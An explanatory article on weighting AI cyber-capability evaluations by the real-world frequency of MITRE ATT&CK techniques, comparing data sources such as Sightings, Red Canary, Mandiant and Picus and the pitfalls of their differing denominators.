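# Weighting AI cyber evaluations by how often real attackers use each technique

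## What does it mean to weight a cyber evaluation by how common attack techniques are?

AI developers and outside researchers test how well AI models can carry out parts of a cyberattack. The people who build these evaluations often describe them using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers have used against computer networks, and some report how many of the catalogue's entries their tasks involve. Frequency weighting instead counts each method in proportion to how often it appears in real intrusions, so a task on a method that attackers use every day adds more to the total than a task on one they rarely use.

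### How ATT&CK describes an attack

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, began ATT&CK in 2013. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to exercises in which one team imitated known attackers on a live part of MITRE's own network while another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a common list of attacker behaviour. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques. MITRE now revises the catalogue twice a year and draws mainly on published threat intelligence and incident reports, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

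The catalogue has several levels. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one point of an intrusion, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of it. For example, OS Credential Dumping means extracting passwords from an operating system, and one of its sub-techniques is extracting them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure, the lowest level, is what a particular attacker did with a particular tool. Techniques have identifiers such as T1059, and sub-techniques add three digits, as in T1059.003. A technique can belong to more than one tactic, because the same action can serve different goals.

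The October 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of the catalogue that covers ordinary business networks. Papers from before this year usually count 14 tactics. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that MITRE split one of these, Defense Evasion, in two in version 19.

In August 2021 unidentified attackers spent five days inside an organisation's network and finished by encrypting it. The DFIR Report's *CONTInuing the Bazar Ransomware Story* (2021) gives a day-by-day account of the case, and MITRE's *C0015* (2022) assigns technique identifiers to what the attackers did. The main steps were these:

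| Day | What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attackers probably emailed a password-protected archive containing a malicious Word document. | Initial Access | Phishing: Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001) |
| 1 | A user opened the document and enabled its macros, which fetched the first piece of malware. | Execution | User Execution: Malicious File (T1204.002) |
| 1 | Within two hours the attackers were typing commands themselves, and they went on to search for shared folders. | Discovery | Network Share Discovery (T1135) |
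| 1 | They started Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals also use, on a server. | Execution | Windows Management Instrumentation (T1047) |
| 1 and 4 | They copied company files to an online storage service. | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Web Service: Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002) |
| 2 | They opened a remote desktop session on the backup server and reviewed its settings. | Lateral Movement | Remote Services: Remote Desktop Protocol (T1021.001) |
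| 5 | They installed a remote-control program. | Command and Control | Remote Access Software (T1219) |
| 5 | They launched the Conti ransomware, which encrypted most of the machines in the network's domain. | Impact | Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486) |

MITRE's full entry for the case has 34 tags, which fall under 28 techniques. Those 28, about an eighth of the current 227, were enough for a complete ransomware attack.

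Tagging also involves judgement. The DFIR Report describes an attempt to dump LSASS memory on the fifth day. MITRE's entry has no tag for credential dumping, and it lists the program involved, Process Hacker, only as a tool the attackers obtained. Counts of techniques across many such entries depend on decisions like these.

### Tasks, tags and coverage

A typical evaluation task is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver has to break into a system or solve a security puzzle to find a hidden string of text, the flag. In the tests that Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind (*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, 2025), for example, the model receives an attacker's goal, some details of the environment and instructions for using a command line. It can then issue up to 30 commands, and it succeeds if the flag appears in a command, in a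 command's output or in the model's own text. The result for a set of tasks is the percentage of successful attempts.

Task designers tag each task with the ATT&CK techniques a solver has to use. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), an evaluation of AI systems at penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), links network scans to Active Scanning and to Gather Victim Host Information. *CritBench* (2026) maps its 81 tasks, which are set in digital electricity substations, to the separate ATT&CK matrix for industrial control systems to describe the benchmark's scope. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), the tasks in 3CB, a benchmark from 2024, also follow ATT&CK.

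Coverage is the share of catalogued techniques that at least one task exercises. A suite that touches 40 of the 227 techniques has a coverage of about 18%. (The word has other uses: the same survey defines coverage as the breadth of scenarios that an agent can solve, which already brings the agent's success into the figure.)

In the sense used here, coverage describes the suite, not the model. *CRAKEN* (2025), a paper on an AI agent for capture-the-flag challenges, groups the challenges in an existing benchmark by technique. With the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 6 of the 36 Exploitation for Client Execution challenges and 3 of the 11 Brute Force challenges. Each group would add exactly one technique to a coverage count, regardless of how many challenges it contained or how many the agent solved.

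An evaluation may also cover a technique but test only some of the ways to carry it out. Strom and colleagues make this point about defensive tools, and it applies to evaluations too. An attacker can learn a computer's network settings with the Windows program ipconfig.exe or with a PowerShell command. Both belong to the same technique, but a tool that watches only for the first will miss the second. Strom and colleagues therefore say that anyone who maps to ATT&CK should be able to explain which procedures they cover. They also call full coverage unrealistic and warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist.

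Weighting by how common techniques are addresses a problem with ordinary coverage counts, which give a rare technique the same value as a near-universal one. With an unweighted count, adding tasks on obscure techniques can raise an evaluation's score even if it leaves out techniques that attackers use in almost every intrusion.

### Weighted coverage and weighted performance

Weighting replaces the count of techniques with a sum of weights:

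**weighted coverage = sum of the weights of the covered techniques ÷ sum of the weights of all techniques**

If every technique has the same weight, the formula gives ordinary coverage again. If the weights follow prevalence, meaning how often a technique appears in some stated body of data, the result is the share of observed technique use that falls on techniques for which the suite has a task. Take a catalogue of only five techniques, with weights invented for the purpose, and two suites that each cover two of them:

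| Technique | Weight (invented) | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | 50 | covered | – |
| Remote Services | 25 | covered | – |
| Phishing | 15 | – | – |
| Brute Force | 8 | – | covered |
| Weaken Encryption | 2 | – | covered |
| **Ordinary coverage** | | 40% | 40% |
| **Weighted coverage** | | 75% | 10% |

The two suites are equal by the ordinary count, but Suite A is far ahead by the weighted one. Weighted coverage can be calculated before any model attempts a task, and Suite A's would still be 75% if a model failed every task in it.

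Weighted performance is a different quantity, and it is easy to confuse with weighted coverage. Here each technique's weight multiplies the model's success rate on that technique:

**weighted performance = sum of (weight × success rate) ÷ sum of the weights**

Suppose that a suite tests only Command and Scripting Interpreter and Brute Force, and that an agent does as well on them as the CRAKEN agent did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 2 of 15 challenges on the first (13%) and 3 of 11 on the second (27%). The plain average of the two rates is 20%. With the invented weights of 50 and 8, it falls to 15% because the agent did worse on the technique with the larger weight. The score also depends on how evaluators treat the three techniques that the suite leaves out. Counting them as failures means dividing by the full 100 instead of by 58, which lowers the score to 9%. A weighted performance figure therefore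 means little without a list of the techniques included in the denominator.

Both formulas also depend on accurate tags. *CRAKEN* places Brute Force among its "crypto and web techniques", whereas ATT&CK defines it as guessing or cracking passwords to get into accounts. The formulas could then apply a weight based on real password attacks to a cryptography puzzle, and the result would provide little evidence about password attacks even if the arithmetic were correct.

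### What a weight is for

Frequency weighting came from defenders, who cannot build detection rules for every technique at once. MITRE's *Top ATT&CK Techniques*, a method and calculator for security teams, calls defending against every technique "simply not practical" and ranks them instead, with prevalence as one of its criteria. Prevalence is a sound criterion for that job because a rule that catches a technique found in half of all intrusions has a chance to work far more often than a rule for a technique found in one intrusion in a thousand.

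An evaluator of AI models who borrows these weights might want them to answer either of two questions.

One question is whether the suite resembles real attacks. Frequency is a natural weight here, since the question is about what attackers usually do. A benchmark made up of cryptography puzzles would correctly score badly. But the score reflects only which techniques the suite includes, not whether it links them as an attacker would. Real attackers work through an attack chain, the ordered stages of an intrusion from first research on the target to the final objective. Rodriguez and colleagues use a well-known seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious file or code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and a single intrusion need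 not include all of them. A suite could therefore cover every technique in the 2021 ransomware case without requiring a model to get from the Word document to the encrypted network.

The other question is whether the suite shows where AI would change what attackers can do. This change is called uplift, which is the increase in attackers' success, number, speed or reach that AI causes, compared with the same attackers without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where it lets attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

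Uplift depends heavily on bottlenecks, the steps that account for a large share of an attack's cost or cause a large share of its failures. Suppose an attack has three steps that independently succeed 95%, 90% and 10% of the time. The whole attack succeeds in about 8.6% of attempts. An AI system that makes the first step always succeed raises that to 9%, while one that doubles the third step's success rate to 20% raises it to about 17%. This calculation does not depend on how many other attackers use each technique. Real bottlenecks are harder to identify, and Rodriguez and colleagues concede that putting numbers on an attacker's costs is subjective and depends on context.

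The ransomware case shows that the two questions can have different answers. The operators left some parameters in their commands unchanged, and The DFIR Report took these errors as a sign that they were copying from a playbook, probably a leaked manual for Conti ransomware. The playbook already gave them the commands for exploring a network. An AI model that can issue the same commands resembles a real attacker quite closely, but it may add little to what these attackers could already do. By contrast, finding a previously unknown software vulnerability can take experts months, so even partial automation could save an attacker a great deal of time.

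Some evidence from actual misuse suggests that how often a technique is used can be a poor guide to risk. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber use. Commodity techniques such as spearphishing appeared at roughly the same rate among the highest-risk and lowest-risk actors. This finding is not conclusive, because the risk score is Anthropic's own and measures how concerning a case is rather than measured uplift.

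Frequency data also describe only past attacks. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes a catalogue of the ways malicious actors could use advanced AI, which would combine real-world evidence with what research suggests is possible. A possible method that nobody has yet used has a frequency of zero, so a strict frequency weight would remove it from the score.

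An evaluator who wants a suite that resembles real attacks has good reason to weight techniques by frequency, provided the counts are good enough. It is much less clear that the same weights can show how much AI adds to what attackers can do. That would require attackers to need the most help with the techniques they use most. Otherwise, frequency would have to enter the calculation in some other way.

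## Where do figures on technique frequency come from, and what does each count?

Several organisations publish figures on how often attackers use each technique, but they count different things. In the 2021 ransomware case, for example, a company that investigated the whole intrusion would record it once, with 28 techniques if it tagged the case as MITRE did. Security software on the victim's computers could have sent hundreds of alerts, many of them for the same technique. A malware laboratory would examine the files the attackers left behind and learn nothing about the remote desktop session on the backup server. A monitoring service that stopped the attack on the first day would not have seen the encryption.

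All of these four would describe the attack correctly but arrive at different frequencies. So an evaluator who wants to use a published percentage as a weight has to find out what it is a percentage of.

### Events that security tools report

MITRE's attempt to measure frequency directly is called Sightings. The threat reports behind ATT&CK tend to cover new techniques and leave out the ones that attackers use repeatedly. *ATT&CK Sightings*, which announced a pilot of the project, gives this as one reason for asking security companies and other organisations to contribute raw records.

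A sighting is one such record, and the evidence behind it can be strong or weak. MITRE illustrates this with Mimikatz, a program that steals Windows passwords. If a security tool detects Mimikatz extracting passwords from memory, that is a direct sighting of a technique. If the file is on a machine but nobody saw it run, or if a filter blocked it on the way in, that is a direct sighting of software. If an organisation only shares the file's digital fingerprint with others, that is an indirect sighting of software. For software sightings, the techniques are taken from what the program can do, so they may include some the attacker never used.

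MITRE asked contributors to report an attack as one sighting even if it involved several techniques, and to list all of them. But this only works if the contributor knows which events belong to the same attack. An automated tool that cannot connect two alerts may send two sightings, so the number of sightings can differ from the number of attacks.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre funded by participating organisations, has published two analyses of technique sightings. The first covers April 2019 to July 2021. The Center began with over 6 million sightings and reduced them to 1.1 million, covering 184 techniques.

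The second is the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Sightings Ecosystem v2.0.0* (2024). According to its *Introduction*, the Center analysed over 1 million security events spanning 26 months with six organisations: the security companies AttackIQ and Fortinet, the Cyber Threat Alliance, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, the bank JP Morgan Chase, and Verizon Business. The introduction does not give the start or end month, but the data include the beginning of 2023.

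There seems to be no version of Sightings newer than 2.0.0. The documentation still carried that number in February 2026, and the project page, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Sightings Ecosystem*, mentioned no successor at the end of May 2026. Weights taken from Sightings today are therefore based on data that are at least about two years old.

The five most common techniques in version 2 over the full 26 months were, in order, Command and Scripting Interpreter, Obfuscated Files or Information (disguising malicious code), Ingress Tool Transfer (copying tools into the victim's network), Modify Registry (changing the database of Windows settings) and Indicator Removal (deleting traces). The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Additional Analysis* shows that Command and Scripting Interpreter led until 2023, when a surge put Modify Registry first. The Center does not know whether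 attackers or detection tools had changed.

The same analysis reports that nearly 80% of the records are raw, meaning no human has validated them, and that around 90% concern Windows. The United States has about ten times as many sightings as any other country, and Brazil and Argentina come next because one contributor does most of its business in South America. Nearly a quarter of sightings come from manufacturing, though only 66% of the data include a sector. A ranking from these records therefore mainly reflects American organisations with Windows computers.

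The ranking also depends on how ATT&CK divides up behaviour, so it can change even when attackers do nothing differently. Timestomp, which means altering a file's dates to hide when it was changed, was originally among the top 15. It dropped off the list because MITRE had merged it into Indicator Removal and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense converted all its records to version 14 of the catalogue, which raised the count for Indicator Removal.

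### Confirmed threats and investigated intrusions

Red Canary counts only threats that it has confirmed in its customers' systems. It sells monitoring for attacks, so it has an interest in showing that attacks get past other defences. The security company Zscaler bought it in 2025, according to Witts's *Red Canary* (2026).

Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) covers 1,700 organisations in 2025. Red Canary's systems generated 419 million leads, and automated filtering reduced these to 8.5 million potentially malicious events. About 110,000 of those were real threats. The technique figures are based only on the roughly 34,000 threats that Red Canary classed as higher severity.

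According to Red Canary's *Methodology* (2026), the company labels its detection rules with ATT&CK techniques where it can. When a rule leads analysts to a real threat, they can count the rule's techniques. Red Canary excludes authorised security tests, unwanted but mostly harmless software, and attacks that customers' own defences had already blocked. In MITRE's scheme, by contrast, a blocked copy of Mimikatz can count as a sighting. Red Canary tries to stop attackers early, so its figures lean towards the first stages of an intrusion.

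The top technique for 2025 is Cloud Accounts, a sub-technique of Valid Accounts that means logging in to online services with real credentials. Red Canary's *Cloud Accounts* page lists 2,480 threats and 21% of customers affected. If those 2,480 belong to the set of 34,000 threats, the technique appeared in only about 7% of threats. Most of these cases are attempts to take over an account, and Red Canary uses this label partly because ATT&CK offers no better one. The company has also reclassified many suspicious logins through private networks from medium to low severity, which would remove them from a count of higher-severity threats.

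The counts then fall quickly, so a technique can rank near the top of this list and still appear in few threats. Data from Cloud Storage, in fourth place, appears in 659, or about 2% of the 34,000.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, sells investigations and security advice. Organisations usually bring it in when they need help with an intrusion. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers targeted attacks that it identified in 2025, and Mandiant says the work took more than 500,000 hours. The number of investigations must be above 400, because the smallest industry in the breakdown accounts for 0.2% of them, and one case in 400 would be 0.25%.

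Command and Scripting Interpreter was the most frequent technique in Mandiant's data for 2025, at 45.9%, followed by Data Staged (gathering files in one place before stealing them), at 39.6%. The column is labeled only "Percent", but each figure is probably the percentage of investigations in which attackers used the technique at least once. The top ten add up to about 302%, so they can't be shares of all the techniques observed, and Mandiant gives percentages of investigations elsewhere in the report.

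The sub-technique figures also overlap. Windows Command Shell is at 26.2% and PowerShell at 24.0%. Together they exceed the 45.9% for their parent technique, Command and Scripting Interpreter, because some attackers used both. An evaluator who adds up sub-techniques to get a figure for the parent would count those cases twice.

An average Mandiant case involved three of the ten leading techniques. At Red Canary, only 46% of detections over the past five years involved even one of its ten most common techniques. Some of the gap arises because Mandiant's investigators reconstruct an intrusion from start to finish, while Red Canary's monitoring service may have seen only the event that revealed the attacker.

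The top ten techniques from three of the sources are listed below. Red Canary's order comes from its *Threat sounds vol. 6* (2026), a music playlist with a song for each technique. Only the Mandiant list includes percentages.

| Rank | Center for Threat-Informed Defense (Sightings version 2) | Red Canary, 2025 | Mandiant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command and Scripting Interpreter | Cloud Accounts | Command and Scripting Interpreter (45.9%) |
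| 2 | Obfuscated Files or Information | PowerShell | Data Staged (39.6%) |
| 3 | Ingress Tool Transfer | Windows Command Shell | File and Directory Discovery (33.5%) |
| 4 | Modify Registry | Data from Cloud Storage | Remote Services (30.6%) |
| 5 | Indicator Removal | Ingress Tool Transfer | Exploit Public-Facing Application (27.7%) |
| 6 | User Execution | Email Forwarding Rule | Obfuscated Files or Information (27.2%) |
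| 7 | Hide Artifacts | Windows Management Instrumentation | Indicator Removal (24.8%) |
| 8 | Process Injection | Malicious Copy and Paste | Ingress Tool Transfer (24.5%) |
| 9 | OS Credential Dumping | Email Hiding Rules | System Owner/User Discovery (24.0%) |
| 10 | Remote Services | Obfuscated Files or Information | External Remote Services (23.8%) |

The lists do not all use the same level of the catalogue. Red Canary ranks PowerShell and Windows Command Shell separately, while the other two lists include them in Command and Scripting Interpreter. Cloud Accounts may come first on Red Canary's list partly because its nearest competitor, Command and Scripting Interpreter, is split in two.

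### Malware samples

Picus Security, which sells software that simulates attacks to test a company's defences, bases its figures on malicious files. For *The Red Report 2026* (2026), its researchers analysed over 1.1 million files and linked 15.5 million actions to ATT&CK. Williams (2026), in *Hackers ditch noisy ransomware for stealthy data theft*, says the files were unique and collected in 2025.

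Process Injection, which hides malicious code inside a legitimate running program, is first on Picus's list for the third year in a row, at 30%, according to Cyber Magazine's *Picus Red Report 2026 Finds 38% Drop in Ransomware Attacks*. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Red Report 2026 Shows Attackers Favor Stealth Over Disruption* specifies that this is 30% of the malware samples. Command and Scripting Interpreter is second, followed by Credentials from Password Stores, Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion (checking whether security researchers are observing the malware) and Application Layer Protocol (hiding communications in ordinary internet traffic).

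The files are unique, so each counts once, whether it reached one victim or ten thousand. Malware produced in many slightly different versions could therefore affect the result far more than a single file that spread widely.

A count of files also leaves out what attackers do without malware. A phone call to a help desk, for example, leaves no file to analyse. Mandiant found that voice phishing, in which attackers talk people into giving them access, was the second most common way into a network in 2025. It accounted for 11% of the investigations in which the company could identify the entry point. Malware counts are therefore a reasonable guide to what malicious programs do, but a poor guide to whole intrusions.

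### Groups, reports and accounts

Researchers can calculate frequencies from the ATT&CK catalogue itself, in which MITRE lists the techniques that each known group or piece of malware has used. They count how many entries include each technique. A 2022 analysis of this kind found that 44 of 188 techniques were each used by at least 10% of the catalogued adversaries. It also identified five hub techniques, which connect to many others.

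A count of groups records only whether each group has used a technique, not how often. A group that sent one malicious email years ago counts for as much under phishing as a group that sends thousands every week. The data also cover no fixed period, because a technique stays in a group's entry after the group stops using it. The figure measures how widely a technique has spread among known attackers. That could help an evaluator who wants to know which skills attackers have in common, but it cannot show how many victims face a technique in a given year.

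Other researchers count the techniques described in published reports, as a 2024 study did for state-linked groups. If they count each report separately, a campaign that ten companies write about can weigh ten times as much as one that a single company covers. Merging the reports by group reduces this problem but loses any information about how often each group attacked. Either way, the result depends on what security companies chose to publish, and MITRE warns that using threat reports as raw data on prevalence "might give deceiving answers".

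Anthropic's data come from banned accounts that attackers used to access its AI models. Guru and colleagues mapped 13,873 actions by the 832 accounts, nearly 17 per account, to 482 techniques. The 482 must include sub-techniques, because the current catalogue has only 227 techniques without them. Some of the results also went into Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Anthropic sells the models and decides which accounts to ban, so its data describe malicious users it caught on its own service.

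These data are relevant to evaluations of AI models because they cover attackers who already use AI. But they count what attackers ask a model to do, which is not the same as what they do most often in attacks. Attackers may ask for help with tasks they find difficult or tedious and do the rest themselves. A high frequency in these data could therefore indicate demand for help with a technique, which none of the other sources measures.

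### What a percentage means in each source

The same observations can produce figures that differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on the denominator. In Picus's data, an average sample used 12 techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Digital Parasite” Warning as Attackers Favor Stealth for Extortion*. If 100 samples used 12 techniques each, and 30 of those samples used Process Injection, the technique would appear in 30% of samples but account for only 30 of the 1,200 technique uses, or 2.5%.

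Both figures are correct, but the first measures how likely a sample is to use Process Injection, while the second measures its share of all observed technique use. Weighted coverage is supposed to add up shares of the second kind. An evaluator who took 30% for one technique from Picus and 7% for another from Red Canary would be comparing malware files with confirmed threats, so the ratio between the two weights would have no clear meaning.

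Even figures from a single report can have different denominators. Mandiant reports that attackers got in through exploits, meaning attacks on software vulnerabilities, in 32% of the investigations that established how they entered. The report's table of techniques lists the closest ATT&CK technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, at 27.7%. The two figures do not necessarily contradict each other, since they differ in both definition and denominator.

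The last column of the following table shows what it would mean if each source reported a technique at 30%. The figures are approximate.

| Source | Unit | Period | What "30%" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings, first analysis | Sighting | April 2019 to July 2021 | 330,000 of the 1.1 million sightings involve the technique, from an unknown number of attacks. |
| Center for Threat-Informed Defense (Sightings version 2) | Sighting, mostly unchecked by humans | 26 months, including early 2023 | At least 300,000 of over 1 million sightings involve the technique, again from an unknown number of attacks. |
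| Red Canary | Confirmed higher-severity threat | 2025 | The technique appears in 10,200 of 34,000 threats. As a share of customers, 30% would instead mean 510 of 1,700 organisations. |
| Mandiant | Investigated intrusion (the likely unit) | 2025 | Attackers used the technique at least once in three of every ten cases. |
| Picus | Unique malware file | 2025 | Some 330,000 files can carry out the technique, regardless of how many victims they reached. |
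| Guru and colleagues | Account banned for malicious cyber use | About a year, to mid-2026 | The technique appears in the activity of 250 of 832 accounts. As a share of actions, it would mean 4,160 of 13,873. |
| ATT&CK catalogue (2022 analysis) | Catalogued adversary | No fixed period | Three in ten known adversaries have used the technique at some time. |
| Mined threat reports | Published report, or group | Depends on the collection | Three in ten reports mention the technique, or three in ten groups have used it according to the reports. |

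## How far do the sources agree, and what do they miss?

The sources agree on a few very common techniques but rank most of the others differently. Their different units would matter less if the rankings were roughly the same, because an evaluator could then use any source's ranking.

### A comparison of 22 reports

*Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023), by the research firm Cyentia, compares 22 public sources taken from industry reports of 2022 and early 2023. It sorts them into four main types: telemetry (automatic records from security tools), incident response, managed services (companies that monitor their customers' networks) and open-source intelligence (public reports). Tidal Cyber, which sells software for prioritising techniques, commissioned the study. The sources include earlier reports by Mandiant, Red Canary and Picus, and the first Sightings analysis, so the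 study isn't an independent check on any of them.

Only 11 sources gave percentages. Some were percentages of cases, others of detections, and others of all techniques observed. The incident-response company Arete put Data Encrypted for Impact at 100%, because its report covered only ransomware cases. An average that included this figure would make encryption look far more common than it is.

Cyentia therefore converted all the frequencies to ranks, rescaled the ranks because some sources listed many more techniques than others, and then averaged them. It dropped the techniques that only one source had reported, which left 113. Account Discovery ranked first, Command and Scripting Interpreter second and System Owner/User Discovery third.

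The ranking of techniques varies a great deal with the type of source. Cyentia made a separate top ten for each of the four source types and counted 36 different techniques out of a possible 40, although its chart seems to show no more than 34. Command and Scripting Interpreter is on three of the four lists. Nine of the ten techniques on the open-source list are on no other list, and Cyentia suspects that public reports lack the detail of a forensic investigation.

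Averaging ranks also has a weakness, because the published steps don't lower a technique's rank when a report omits it. A technique that a few sources rank near the top can therefore finish above one that many sources rank in the middle. This may explain why Command and Scripting Interpreter is the only technique among both the ten most frequent and the ten most widely reported.

Of the 193 techniques then in the catalogue, 36% appeared in none of the 22 sources, and only 23% appeared in at least five. Of the 401 sub-techniques, 85% went unreported, but nine of the sources did not use sub-techniques at all. The number of techniques a source listed depended more on how closely analysts had examined the attacks than on how many attacks it covered. The DFIR Report had one of the five broadest lists, though it covered only about 14 cases.

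### Splunk's pooled figures

*Zoom. Enhance!*, the first edition of an annual analysis by the software company Splunk, combines figures for 2020 to 2022 from Mandiant, Red Canary, Sightings and about 43 alerts from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Its result sounds more reassuring, with public and private reporting on the top techniques differing by only 7.5% on average. This presumably means percentage points, since Splunk subtracted one percentage from the other.

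Both results can be true, because two averages can be close even when the figures behind them are far apart. Splunk's data for Obfuscated Files or Information show this well:

| Source | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Canary (private) | no figure | 6% | 19.4% |
| Mandiant (private) | 31.3% | 52.6% | 51.4% |
| CISA alerts (public) | 31.3% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

The five private figures average 32.1% and the three public ones 30.6%, a difference of less than two points. But Red Canary and Mandiant, both private sources, were almost 47 points apart in 2021.

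The two analyses also measured different things. Cyentia checked whether the same techniques reached the top ten, while Splunk measured the difference only for techniques already near the top. Even a 7.5-point difference can change a ranking considerably. In Mandiant's 2025 list, the fifth technique is at 27.7% and the tenth at 23.8%, so losing 7.5 points would drop the fifth off the list. Splunk's own post says that "there is not strong consistency across the group".

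The public figures are also very rough. CISA's percentages are consistent with 16 alerts in 2020, 13 in 2021 and 14 in 2022, so one alert changes a figure by six to eight points. The drop in Obfuscated Files or Information from 46.2% to 14.3% would be a change from six alerts to two.

Splunk's dataset had grown to more than 2,400 observations over five years by its third edition, *Macro-ATT&CK 2024*. Splunk warns there that outliers can distort an average, and it adds a separate test that a technique passes if at least three of the four sources rank it in their top 15. The techniques on the resulting shortlist also appeared in more than 20% of incidents on average, according to Splunk's *Macro ATT&CK for a TTP Snack* (2024). The three-source test is the sounder of the two criteria because it does not require the percentages to share a denominator.

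### What the sensors miss

An attacker who reads a company's staff list online, or registers a domain name for a fake login page, touches nothing the company monitors. ATT&CK puts this kind of preparation under two tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. Cyentia's sources reported only two techniques from Reconnaissance and one from Resource Development.

Sightings has the same gap. Version 2 contains no record of 61 techniques, about 26% of the catalogue at the time, and Reconnaissance is missing the largest share of its techniques. But the Center for Threat-Informed Defense attributes only seven of the 61 to these early stages. Another 12 concern cloud services and containers (packaged software that runs in isolation), and four concern networks. That leaves 38 that security tools could have detected on ordinary Windows, Linux or Mac computers. Attackers may rarely use some of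 these, and the contributors' tools may have had no rule for detecting others, but there is no way to tell which from the data.

### Better detection can look like more attacks

Suppose attackers use a technique in 400 attacks every year. A security tool detects 10% of them in the first year and, after an update, 60% in the second. The number of detected attacks rises from 40 to 240, even though attackers used the technique just as often. An evaluator who used these counts as weights would give the technique six times as much weight in the second year.

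The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that changed configurations may have caused some of the changes in its data. The surge in Modify Registry could be an example, because contributors had hardly reported the technique before. Command and Scripting Interpreter also had surges, but contributors had reported it steadily until then. The Center therefore thinks a changed configuration is a less likely cause in that case, and suggests that attackers really used the technique more or that new contributors joined.

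A change in what a company counts can have a similar effect. In Splunk's data, Red Canary's figure for Command and Scripting Interpreter rises from 5% in 2020 to 24% in 2021 and 53.4% in 2022, while Mandiant's falls from 51.3% to 44.9% in 2022. Splunk describes Red Canary's rise as a sharp increase in detection. But the 53.4% also appears in Cyentia's data, and Cyentia notes that Red Canary's figures there are percentages of affected customers. If the earlier figures were percentages of threats, part of the rise would come from the change of unit.

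False alarms are another problem because most records in Sightings version 2 are unchecked. The technique label on an unchecked record depends on the tool and its settings, and a badly configured rule can attach the same wrong label thousands of times. In Red Canary's figures for 2025, only about 1.3% of the potentially malicious events left after automated filtering were real threats. Sightings contributors may filter their data more strictly, so the share of false records in Sightings could be much smaller.

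Human checking improves the data, but analysts can disagree about how to label the same activity. If an attacker uses a stolen account to run a program through PowerShell, one analyst may record PowerShell and another Valid Accounts. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends recording both.

Das, Banik and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of disagreement in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*. They mapped 150 threat reports to ATT&CK by hand, and two researchers then independently judged 147 of the technique labels as supported, partly supported or unsupported. The two agreed on 132 (90%). Because most labels were correct, two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67. After the two settled their differences, the team changed or removed 34 of the labels (23%). The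 two researchers were checking labels that someone else had chosen. Analysts who choose from almost 700 techniques and sub-techniques have a harder job and might well disagree more often.

### Techniques counted more than once

Valid Accounts belonged to four tactics in the version of the catalogue that Cyentia used. An attacker can log in with a stolen password to enter a network, stay there, gain higher permissions or avoid suspicion. Part of the overlap arose because MITRE cross-listed techniques from other tactics under Defense Evasion if they also helped attackers get past defences. CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)* reproduces the older definition of Defense Evasion that describes this practice.

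Most sources count a technique without stating the tactic, and Cyentia often found the same figure repeated under every tactic the technique belongs to. Adding up such a table counts Valid Accounts four times, because it belongs to four tactics. If Valid Accounts and Brute Force each had 100 observations and Brute Force appeared under one tactic, the total would be 500 instead of 200, and Valid Accounts would get 80% of the weight instead of half. Cyentia's own list of the ten most reported techniques has this flaw. It contains only six different techniques, because Valid Accounts appears four times and Process Injection twice.

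The problem affects a limited part of the catalogue, since only 25 of the 193 techniques belonged to more than one tactic. An evaluator can avoid it by counting each identifier once, but it is harder to avoid when calculating a separate total for each tactic, because some uses serve two purposes. For example, MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017, last revised May 2026) records that the espionage group APT33 used valid accounts both to get in and to gain higher permissions.

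### Changes to the catalogue

The dataset by Das and colleagues has 15 tactics, including Stealth, while Cyentia's study had 14. In its April 2026 revision, MITRE split the old Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers attempts to hide or to look like normal activity, and Defense Impairment, which covers attacks on security tools, such as turning off a firewall.

MITRE reused Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005, for Stealth. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, warns that a search for this identifier may return older Defense Evasion alerts as well as newer Stealth alerts. Suppose a company used to record 100 Defense Evasion alerts a year, 60 for hiding and 40 for disabling defences. After the revision, its yearly count for TA0005 would fall to 60 even though the attacks were the same.

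Technique identifiers changed too. According to Elastic, MITRE merged Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and gave the remaining sub-techniques new identifiers. A weight calculated from older data would be listed under T1562, but a task that tests disabling security tools would be tagged T1685 in the current catalogue. Unless the evaluator maps the old identifier to the new one, the task gets no weight, even though attackers have disabled security tools for years.

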